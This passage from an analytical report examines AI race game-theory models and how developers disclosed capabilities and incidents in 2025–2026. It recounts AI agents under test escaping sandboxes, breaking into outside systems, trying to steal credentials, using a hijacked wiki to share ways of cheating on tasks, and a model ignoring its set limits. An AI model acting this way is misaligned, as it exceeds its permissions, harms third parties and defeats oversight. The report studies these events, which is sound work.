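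Their formula shows how quickly confidence can fall. Suppose both firms start with a 50% belief that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, each would need two years on average to solve it. After a year without an announcement, at a stage when both would announce a success, the belief drops to:

0.5e^(−1) ÷ (0.5e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ 27%

If a firm could learn only from its own failure, its belief would still be 38%. The rival's silence accounts for the difference.

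A firm has the most to gain from hiding a success just before its rival is due to quit. If p is the chance that the rival has already solved the first stage, Song and Zhao's payoffs imply that hiding gains the firm (1 − p)/2 of the final prize, or 40% when p is 20%. This suggests that an AI developer has the most reason to hide a success when it comes from a method that rivals are about to abandon.

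The comparison with AI is imperfect because disclosure in the model means handing over the solution. AI developers can announce a result to attract customers and investors while keeping the method secret, so rivals learn less. Rivals do still learn that the method can work. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning, but competitors could see that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a comparable model four months later, though it may already have been working on one.

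Researchers can also disclose in the reverse order, hiding a new result at first and publishing it once it has matured. Song and Zhao describe a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which researchers do this when a solution becomes more valuable as its owner improves it. That seems closer to how developers treat a new AI system, which they test and refine before launch.

### Is a race safer when rivals know each other's strength?

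*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early mathematical model of safety in an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that disaster is more likely when teams have more information, including information about their own capability.

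Suppose two teams each have a capability equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each cares only about winning without a disaster. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it went any higher, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to zero. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to 67%.

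Real developers know roughly how capable their own systems are. If each team in the example knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability, and the average risk is again 67%. So in this case hiding capability from rivals doesn't make the race safer on average, but it changes which races are dangerous. When capabilities are public, the risk is 95% in a race with a lead of 0.05 but only 20% in a race with a lead of 0.8. When they are private, a winner with a capability of 0.9 accepts a 55% risk even if its rival is far behind.

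Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, identify two opposing effects of revealing rivals' capabilities. A leader may discover that it is far enough ahead to be careful, or two competitors may discover that they are almost level and cut corners on safety. Whether openness helps therefore depends partly on how close the race is. The leading AI companies often release models of similar ability within months of each other, so the harmful effect may well be larger for them.

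Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that Armstrong's model leaves out the incentives behind teams' investment decisions. The model also lets each team decide only once, so no team can respond to another's choice. This matters for secrecy because one of the main reasons to watch a rival is to react to what it does.

### A race that firms can slow down

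Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a speed of progress between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

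Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold at speed g. Before any disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is:

e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

In the model, α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. By assumption, α is greater than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at a rate r.

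Suppose for now that each firm sees the other's capability immediately, and that the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) is a constant h whenever the leader is above the threshold. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last, because either firm earns more by racing whatever the other does. If h is above (1 − g)α, constant racing can't last, because a firm gains by holding back for a while even against a rival that never does. Between those values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety or greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain. So does more patience, if the danger grows with distance above the threshold.

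### How much secrecy pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's latest work is hidden from its rival. A firm sees its rival's capability only after a lag of L, when the rival deploys the system. If both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race, the other keeps pacing for a time L before it finds out and races too. By then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which its rival can never close because both are now at top speed.

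Whether this is worth doing depends on two values, both measured from the time when the decision can first affect profits. Pacing forever is worth:

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

With a constant hazard, racing in secret is worth:

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + h and b = r − α + β + h. The first term covers the period before the rival notices, and the second covers the race that follows. B(L) rises with L, because a longer lag gives the secret racer a bigger lead.

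Their Proposition 4 states when pacing can last. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough. If it is at least (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any lag. Between these values pacing can last only if L is no longer than the lag at which B(L) equals P(0). (When danger grows with distance above the threshold, the paper replaces h with an "effective hazard", and the middle case also requires that the highest possible hazard stay below (1 − g)α.)

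Take r = 0.3, α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.2. The lower boundary is 0.1 and the upper one 0.25, so this is the middle case. Pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5, or five times a firm's current yearly profit if the unit of time is a year. Racing in secret is worth:

B(L) = 6.67 − 3.33e^(−0.15L)

With no lag, the payoff from cheating is 3.33, well below 5, so neither firm wants to cheat. The payoff rises to 4.20 at a lag of two years and 5.31 at six years. It reaches 5 when e^(−0.15L) = 0.5, which gives L ≈ 4.6 years. At that lag, the secret racer's lead doubles its profits compared with a level race, which is just enough to offset the danger and the lost cooperation.

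A lag of 4.6 years is far longer than the three to nine months Kokotajlo guessed, so with these numbers ordinary secrecy wouldn't stop two firms from pacing. But the answer is very sensitive to the hazard, as the table shows with everything else held fixed.

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Below 10% | None |
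| 0.11 | 10% | 4 months |
| 0.12 | 11% | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 14% | 1.8 years |
| 0.20 | 18% | 4.6 years |
| 0.24 | 21% | 11.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | 22% or more | Any |

With an 11% yearly chance of disaster, developers would benefit from racing in secret if the lag were nine months, but not if it were three. The speed of safety work (g) matters as much. At a hazard of 0.2, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 makes pacing possible at any lag, while lowering it to 0.2 makes pacing possible only if the lag is no longer than about eight months.

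Nobody knows the true values, so a government can't use these figures to decide how much secrecy is too much. But they show why two developers that would both like to go slower might want to see inside each other's companies. Each is better off if its rival can check on it, because the rival then has less reason to fear being cheated. Once the rival has slowed down, however, a firm that wants to cheat gains from every extra month of secrecy.

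A short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, either. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so developers could watch each other closely and still race because each expects the other to.

### Slow detection and low trust

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, gives a more worrying result about slow information. In its model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when the last firm stops. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

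In the model's main numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per unit of time, while racing forever is worth only 1.18 times. Racing forever is still an equilibrium if news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. A firm that stops alone falls behind and loses business, and the danger continues until its rival notices and stops too. If that takes too long, stopping first is worth less than racing. If both firms race forever, disaster is certain eventually. Better equilibria also exist when news is this slow, but nothing in the model makes the firms choose one. If news takes less than 15 units of time on average, every equilibrium in the example ends with both firms stopping.

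These results assume that each firm knows its rival is willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops. Faster detection can then keep both firms from stopping. Suppose two firms plan to stop on the same day, but each could instead keep going until it confirms that the other has stopped. Waiting is dangerous when news is slow, so both may stop as planned, but faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so both wait and neither stops.

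Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach the other firm, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 0.6 units, a firm benefits from stopping first, because a willing rival will quickly do the same.

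This is a real objection to the idea that more transparency always helps, but it applies to a narrow range of cases. In the example, the harm occurs only when each firm thinks there is between about a 7% and a 12% chance that the other is willing to stop. With less trust, the firms race even when detection is slow, and with more trust, faster detection doesn't end their cooperation. Different numbers in the example would give a different range. In January 2026 Amodei said he would prefer a slowdown if competitors did the same, so the leading developers may trust each other more than the firms in this range do, at least in public.

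### What the models leave out

In the September model, a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. If the system is mainly useful for building the next one, as Stix and colleagues suggest, a developer racing in secret would pull ahead faster than Fudenberg and Koh assume, and pacing would hold only with shorter lags. But an internal system could also cause a disaster before anyone outside knew of it, which would make secret racing less attractive to a developer that understood the danger.

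Both papers also model only two firms. A third developer that refused to slow down would put the others at risk and take their customers, so they would have less reason to hold back. In the September model, the firms agree on where the safety threshold is and can't affect how fast it rises, but real developers disagree about how dangerous current systems are and do much of the safety research themselves. Real developers could also mislead each other by releasing a weaker version of their best system, or none at all, whereas in the model a rival's true capability always becomes known after the lag.

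Some omissions make the models too pessimistic. The firms in them care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Many people at AI companies presumably also care about the harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms did too.

The effect of danger also depends on whether the danger remains after firms stop. The July paper briefly considers a technology that stays dangerous even if nobody develops it further. A firm then faces the existing risk whether it stops or not, so only the extra risk from going further can make it stop. If the existing risk is high, the firm has less future profit to protect and may race for longer, which Fudenberg and Koh call a "nothing left to lose" effect. A developer that thinks its rivals have already made disaster likely could reason the same way.

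### Secrecy as protection against theft

Developers may also hide progress because rivals could steal it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies did far too little to protect their secrets, and that China could take both their training methods and the weights of their models. A stolen method saves a rival years of experiments, and stolen weights give it a finished model. He wanted much stricter security, including vetted staff and isolated data centres, and expected companies to need the government's help.

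Aschenbrenner also argued that a safe lead would give the United States time to be careful, while a close race would force it to rush. The example from *Racing to the Precipice* gives the same result, because a leader whose capability is public can choose a level of safety equal to its lead without falling behind. If theft reduced a lead of 0.6 to 0.2, the risk of disaster would rise from 40% to 80%. This assumes that the leader uses the extra time for safety rather than to get further ahead, which would make nobody safer.

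In arguing against secret AGI projects, Kokotajlo says that rivals will race whether or not a developer announces its progress, and that foreign spies will learn much of what the developer hides from the public. If he is right about the spies, the rival government that secrecy was meant to stop would know about the system anyway. Outside scientists, legislators and most of the developer's fellow citizens would not, although they are the people best placed to spot a safety problem or object to the project.

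His claim about rivals is probably too strong. An announcement couldn't speed up companies that were already going as fast as they could, but two cases suggest that Google had room to go faster. Its managers declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the company hurried to launch its own chatbot. Abraham and colleagues mention that in 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was pressing its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. News that a rival had reached AGI would presumably affect companies and governments more than a chatbot did.

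How much an announcement helps rivals depends on what it contains. The weights are by far the most useful thing to steal, and a developer can guard them closely while telling everyone what the model can do. Training methods are harder to protect because researchers know them and change jobs. A system's existence is the hardest thing to keep secret and probably the least useful to a thief, though spies can use it to decide where to look. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore a strong reason to protect weights and methods, but a weaker reason to hide capabilities. It does not support hiding them from the US government, which he wanted to be closely involved.

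A developer might also hide progress for fear of attack. Fudenberg and Koh cite proposals under which the United States and China would keep each other from racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy data centres. A company that believed such threats would have a reason to conceal its work until an attack would come too late to matter. But a rival government that discovered this might attack sooner, because it could no longer trust what it saw.

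### What happens when people play the race

The models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly, but real executives may not. Some evidence on how people behave comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and technology companies trying to develop very advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report the impressions of three facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

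Players concealed a great deal. Those acting as companies generally stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions. Even when players agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it hard to trust each other and often deceived each other. Theft of model weights or training methods was among the most frequent events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and a losing side sometimes used military force to stop the winner from deploying it.

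These results are suggestive at best. The facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this could have steered the stories in certain directions. They built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the racing is unsurprising. They had also filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. The players' dishonesty is somewhat stronger evidence, because the paper describes it as something players did, not as a rule of the game. But unlike real executives, players have no lawyers, shareholders or reputation to worry about, and they can't lose their careers over a lie told in an afternoon's game.

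A model by Abraham and colleagues, published by the American research organisation RAND, applies similar reasoning to two countries. Without knowing the other's choice, each decides whether to develop AGI normally or to go faster and pay less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk, both go faster, even when both would be better off going slowly. If the perceived risk is greater, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

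Both countries in RAND's model have the same information and the same view of the risks, so neither can hide a breakthrough from the other. The model therefore can't show whether secrecy makes a race worse, but it does show that rivals can end up racing without secrets because each expects to lose by slowing down alone. If two developers opened their laboratories to each other, each would still need a reason to believe the other would stop.

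## What developers have withheld and what they have disclosed

The known cases only partly fit economic theory, which suggests that a developer will boast to investors and keep quiet about abilities that would alarm a regulator. Developers have announced some alarming models before selling them, but they have taken months to report what other models did during tests.

Much of the evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got into other organisations' computers while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were testing them. Some of these incidents revealed what unreleased models could do and left traces that outsiders could find. The table lists seven models, then six incidents. Empty cells mark dates that nobody seems to have published.

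| Case | Inside the company | Government told | Public told | What made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | | March 2023 | Product launch |
| ChatGPT | By November 2022 | | 30 November 2022 | Product launch |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By July 2025 | | July 2025 | OpenAI's announcement |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Before 7 April 2026 | Late March 2026 | Leak, then launch on 7 April |
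| OpenAI's mathematics model | By September 2026 | | September 2026 | OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 7 August 2026 | By 7 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's warning |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | | 28 September 2026 | Press report |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations | From April 2026 | | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic's announcement |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems | 11 May 2026 | | 11 September 2026 | Outside researchers |
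| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From May 2026; OpenAI knew weeks before September | | 4 September 2026 | Outside researchers and press |
| Gemini enters three companies | May 2026; Google knew by late July | Date unknown | September 2026 | Press questions |
| OpenAI model enters Medicare portal | 19 June 2026; OpenAI knew by 12 August | 10 September 2026 | 23 September 2026 | Australian officials |
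| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 2026; first signs by 26 May | | 16 and 21 July 2026 | The victim, then OpenAI |

### Models that developers held back

OpenAI had an early version of GPT-4 by August 2022 and released the model the following March. It said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, which would account for most of the gap. Before the release, the public had already been using GPT-4 for five weeks through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, though Microsoft had said only that the chatbot used a new model more powerful than ChatGPT's. In January 2023, Altman called the rumours about GPT-4 ridiculous and said people would be disappointed. That was a fair answer to fans who expected AGI, but it can't have helped anyone guess how good the finished model was.

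OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training data, citing both competition and safety. This doesn't suggest that OpenAI was hiding GPT-4 from a government. Hardly any government had rules for such models at the time, so OpenAI had little to fear from officials.

OpenAI's directors seem to have known less than they should have about ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of its launch from Twitter. She had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, when the board accused him of not being consistently candid, so she had a reason to stress such lapses. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after Altman's return, criticised her for revisiting the affair but didn't dispute her account of the launch.

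Carelessness is a more likely explanation than concealment. ChatGPT was a modestly improved older model with a new interface, so its builders may not have thought the launch worth mentioning. Still, the episode shows that a developer's overseers can miss something important even when no one means to deceive them.

OpenAI has been much quicker to publicise mathematical results. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the result within days, and some mathematicians complained that the early announcement upstaged the students. OpenAI did not release the model, and AI Frontiers noted in August that a release was still months away, although GPT-5 had just come out.

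OpenAI did something similar in autumn 2026. After claiming a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October, all from a model it hadn't released. OpenAI wasn't concealing either model, since officials could read about both in the news. But it chose to show a skill that suited its interests, because mathematical ability impresses investors and recruits and frightens hardly anyone. A model that can write hundreds of proofs can presumably do other things that would interest a regulator more, and the manuscripts reveal little about those.

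Anthropic took the opposite approach with Mythos Preview. It briefed US agencies and then publicised the hacking skill that had led it to hold the model back. The public found out earlier than Anthropic intended, when Fortune reported in late March on a draft announcement that the company had left in an unsecured online data store. The existence of a draft suggests that Anthropic was already planning to tell people.

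GPT-6 Astra is a similar case. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, confirmed the rating on 1 September and began the release two days later. Governments therefore had at least 27 days' notice before the release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the company had suspected this level of risk before 7 August. OpenAI was also less free than usual to stay quiet, because less than three weeks earlier it had admitted that its agents had broken into another company.

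OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September. According to the Journal, OpenAI shelved a release planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. Companies often cancel products without saying so, and a safety regulator would have wanted this one held back. But the regulator would also have wanted to hear about the tests, since a model that ignores its limits can do damage inside the company even if it is never released.

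### Three incidents at OpenAI

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so the next day. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known cyber incident carried out autonomously by AI systems not yet available to the public. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, whose existence OpenAI had to reveal as a result.

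One day is a quick response, but part of OpenAI had noticed warning signs much earlier. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) describes the company's 26 August report, which revealed that an internal team had seen models under test reaching the open internet by 26 May, about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI conceded that it could have acted sooner. The delay looks more like a failure to recognise what the team had found than a decision to hide it, since the company had nothing to gain from letting the tests continue until they harmed someone else.

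OpenAI's silence about the German wiki is harder to excuse. Beginning in May, agents it was testing took over the wiki, a site for programmers, and used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on their tasks. In late August, outside researchers found more than 15,000 of the agents' edits, and they published their findings on 4 September. By then, OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks and had kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to people who spoke to Reuters, as reported in NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The silence was concealment only if the executives wanted to avoid more bad news, and they may just have been too busy.

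OpenAI gave a different reason, saying the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Even by OpenAI's account, someone there considered telling the public and decided not to. Four people told Reuters that some staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one.

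This is the closest case in the table to documented concealment, but the evidence is about withholding information from the public, not from a regulator. LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards* quotes a statement from the next day in which OpenAI said it was working on such matters with dozens of government agencies. OpenAI didn't say whether it had told any of them about the wiki.

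A week later, researchers traced another attack to OpenAI. In May, someone had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. RubyGems had reported the attack at the time without knowing who was behind it. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey report in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* that OpenAI did not confirm its agents were responsible until the researchers published their findings. The company said its agents had been doing harmless tasks and collecting public information, but the researchers said the agents had also tried to steal users' credentials.

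The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reasons in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems, and that both would be bad. The first seems somewhat more likely, because OpenAI was still working through a huge backlog of old test runs. But RubyGems had reported the attack publicly, so OpenAI's reviewers could have checked what their agents were doing on the date of the attack.

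### The Medicare portal

The best timeline of any of these incidents comes from Australia. On 19 June, an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines there got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says this was an experimental model it didn't intend to release, and that it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

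On 23 November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about the incident, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from them. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of runs that it began after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for tip-offs from the public.

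The email came 83 days after the incident. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its model had done. The other 29 are more likely due to a slow process than to concealment, since OpenAI eventually told the agency without any known outside pressure and offered to share its evidence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He was implying that OpenAI had waited until it knew more.

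OpenAI's notice was inaccurate despite the wait. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology for its handling of the affair. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's account, the model had retrieved credentials as well as internal files. Perhaps OpenAI discovered this in between. If so, it would have served the agency better by warning it early and sending corrections later.

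The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia didn't look at the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident until 19 September. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so the government was responsible for part of the delay in telling the public. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breaches on a Wednesday, which was 23 September. Officials had a good reason to wait, since the agency was still repairing the service and an early announcement might have attracted attackers.

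On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports about misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025. They didn't include the Medicare incident, although OpenAI had known about it for at least five weeks. The company warned that the six reports weren't a comprehensive account and didn't reflect the full severity of what it had found.

### What Google and Anthropic did

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the networks of three companies during a test by Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test system connected to the internet. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google in late July, after news of the Hugging Face break-in. Google confirmed the incidents only when The Wall Street Journal asked about them in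 September.

Google gave several reasons for not telling the public, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It said the intrusions did no harm and weren't a sign of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer wants), because Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Google also compared the intrusions to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security flaws and report them to the owner. That comparison is generous to Google, since companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to test their systems.

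Google told the three companies and the US authorities, but it hasn't said when. If it told the authorities soon after hearing from Irregular, the government knew while the public did not, which is the reverse of what many critics fear. If it told them only once journalists started asking, Google's conduct looks much worse. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* mentions the notice to the authorities but not its date.

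Anthropic had much the same problem and disclosed it sooner. On 30 July it said that three of its models, including Mythos 5 and one used only internally, had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests going back to April. It attributed this to a mistake in how the tests were set up. There is no sign that a journalist or a victim forced it to disclose. It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. Some of the events were more than three months old by the July disclosure, but the delay seems to have come mostly from Anthropic not having looked for them.

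### Why the law didn't settle the matter

Most of these developers probably broke no reporting law by waiting. Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, and that three of the four kinds require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

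They doubt that the Hugging Face break-in, the most serious incident in the table, meets all of these conditions. Under the definition, a developer also has to report an incident only once it knows what the incident means, although the point of reporting is to find that out. If the Medicare incident had counted under California's law, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report it and would have missed the deadline by about two weeks.

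Under a framework announced on 16 September, OpenAI aims to disclose incidents faster, publishing straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Staff can report possible incidents, but the company's safety teams decide which ones to make public. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* observed that the process is still internal and voluntary.

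### Disclosures that cost the company something

A disclosure is better evidence of candour if it hurts the company that makes it. The mathematics announcements did OpenAI no harm and probably helped it raise money and hire. The Astra warning is harder to judge, because it invited restrictions but also advertised a very capable product just before launch. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview is hard to judge for the same reason.

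Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, that Mythos 5 had broken into outside organisations, was the one most clearly against the developer's own interest. Anthropic had got the model back only that month after the government's suspension, and it was fighting the Pentagon in two courts over whether it was a supply-chain risk, so the news could have hurt its case. But it may also have had less flattering reasons to disclose. OpenAI had made its own disclosure nine days earlier, so Anthropic's attracted less attention than it would have alone, and Anthropic could expect the truth to come out eventually.

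OpenAI also volunteered some damaging facts. It chose to say in its August report that a team had seen warning signs in May, and its email to Services Australia, though flawed, led to an inquiry and a public apology. But its admissions about the wiki and RubyGems came after researchers had published the evidence. After The New York Times reported that OpenAI's agents had visited US federal websites, the company confirmed it, according to the Czech news report *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje* from Lidovky.cz. OpenAI says the agents collected only public information. Altman admitted the same week that the company had been slower than it wished to review and disclose such incidents.

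### What known cases can't reveal

A table of known cases omits whatever developers have successfully concealed. It can include only failed concealment and what developers chose to announce, so it makes the industry look more open than it is. Suppose that developers have 20 alarming facts and hide ten of them. If outsiders discover five of the hidden facts, they will know of 15 facts in total, a third of which developers had hidden. If outsiders discover only one in every 20 hidden facts, the expected share falls to about 5%, even though developers still hid half.

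This matters more for capabilities than for incidents. When an agent breaks into a company, the victim has records of it, and a few determined researchers can find the traces. Much the same small group found both the wiki and RubyGems attacks within a few weeks by studying public evidence, which suggests that there was much more to find. When a model never leaves its developer's computers, no victim has records of it, and outsiders can learn about it only from the company, a leak or a member of staff.

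The table fits this pattern. Developers were the first to disclose five of the seven cases about models, but only one of the six incidents. This may be because outsiders could discover the accidents but usually not the models. That explanation is at least as likely as developers being open about capabilities and secretive about accidents.

The cases aren't independent of each other either. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to search its old records, and Irregular told Google about Gemini soon afterwards. The timing of the disclosures in August and September therefore mainly reflects when people started looking. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025, and the company expects it to take months.

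Some biases work in the opposite direction. Journalists are more interested in a late or grudging admission than in a prompt, private notice to an official, so the known cases probably include too many of the bad ones. A developer that searches hard for problems will also find more to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI accounts for ten of the 13 cases in the table, and xAI and the Chinese developers for none. The difference may reflect how OpenAI runs its tests, and it doesn't show that xAI and the Chinese developers have had no incidents.

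Even the Australian papers show only when OpenAI's email arrived and what officials did with it, not what OpenAI's staff said to each other between 12 August and 10 September. Messages from those weeks could show whether staff were checking facts, waiting for legal advice or hoping to avoid another scandal. Without them, the evidence for deliberate concealment from a government is weak in every case here, and the cases most likely to provide strong evidence remain unknown outside the companies.

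## Whether claims about current systems survive outside checks

Outsiders can check a developer's claims about what its newest model can do by running the model, if they have access, or by examining what it has produced. They don't have to wait years, as they do with a timeline claim. But such a claim can still mislead people without containing a false statement. The developer may have picked a test that suits its model, run a fair test under unusually helpful conditions, or graded the results itself. The model may also have had more help from people than the announcement suggests.

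Some announcements mix claims about the present with predictions. In September 2026 Amodei wrote on X that Claude had led the discovery of a molecular machine that "we suspect could represent a new gene editing mechanism" (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He was describing work Claude had already done, but the gene editing was a guess that later experiments would have to test. Anthropic's fuller account didn't present the find as an established gene-editing technology, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. Shares in gene-editing companies still fell shortly afterwards.

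### Choosing the test

Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case of a company choosing a test that flattered its model. Meta said that Maverick, a Llama 4 model, had a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. That rating put it in second place. But Meta had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site tested it.

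Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the version was experimental, so the claim was accurate, but readers could learn little from it about the product. Votes also measure what people like, and a model that people enjoy talking to isn't necessarily better at writing software. Yann LeCun had left Meta to start his own company by January 2026, but as its former chief AI scientist he was in a good position to know what had happened. He told the Financial Times that month that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

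Shivalika Singh of the AI company Cohere and her co-authors later reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best result can overstate its model's ability, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each measured rating up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest rating will then be about 20 points too high on average.

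Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic led the leaderboard in March 2026 with 1,503 points, while OpenAI was fourth with 1,481. With a 22-point gap, people would prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time, so luck and selection alone could move a company from fourth place to nearly first, a gain of about twenty points.

### Choosing the conditions

GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 test on 3 September 2026. The test consists of simple games without instructions, and players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured both scores and reports Astra's best results as 62.7% and 99.9% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

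The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so they fit in the context window. ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

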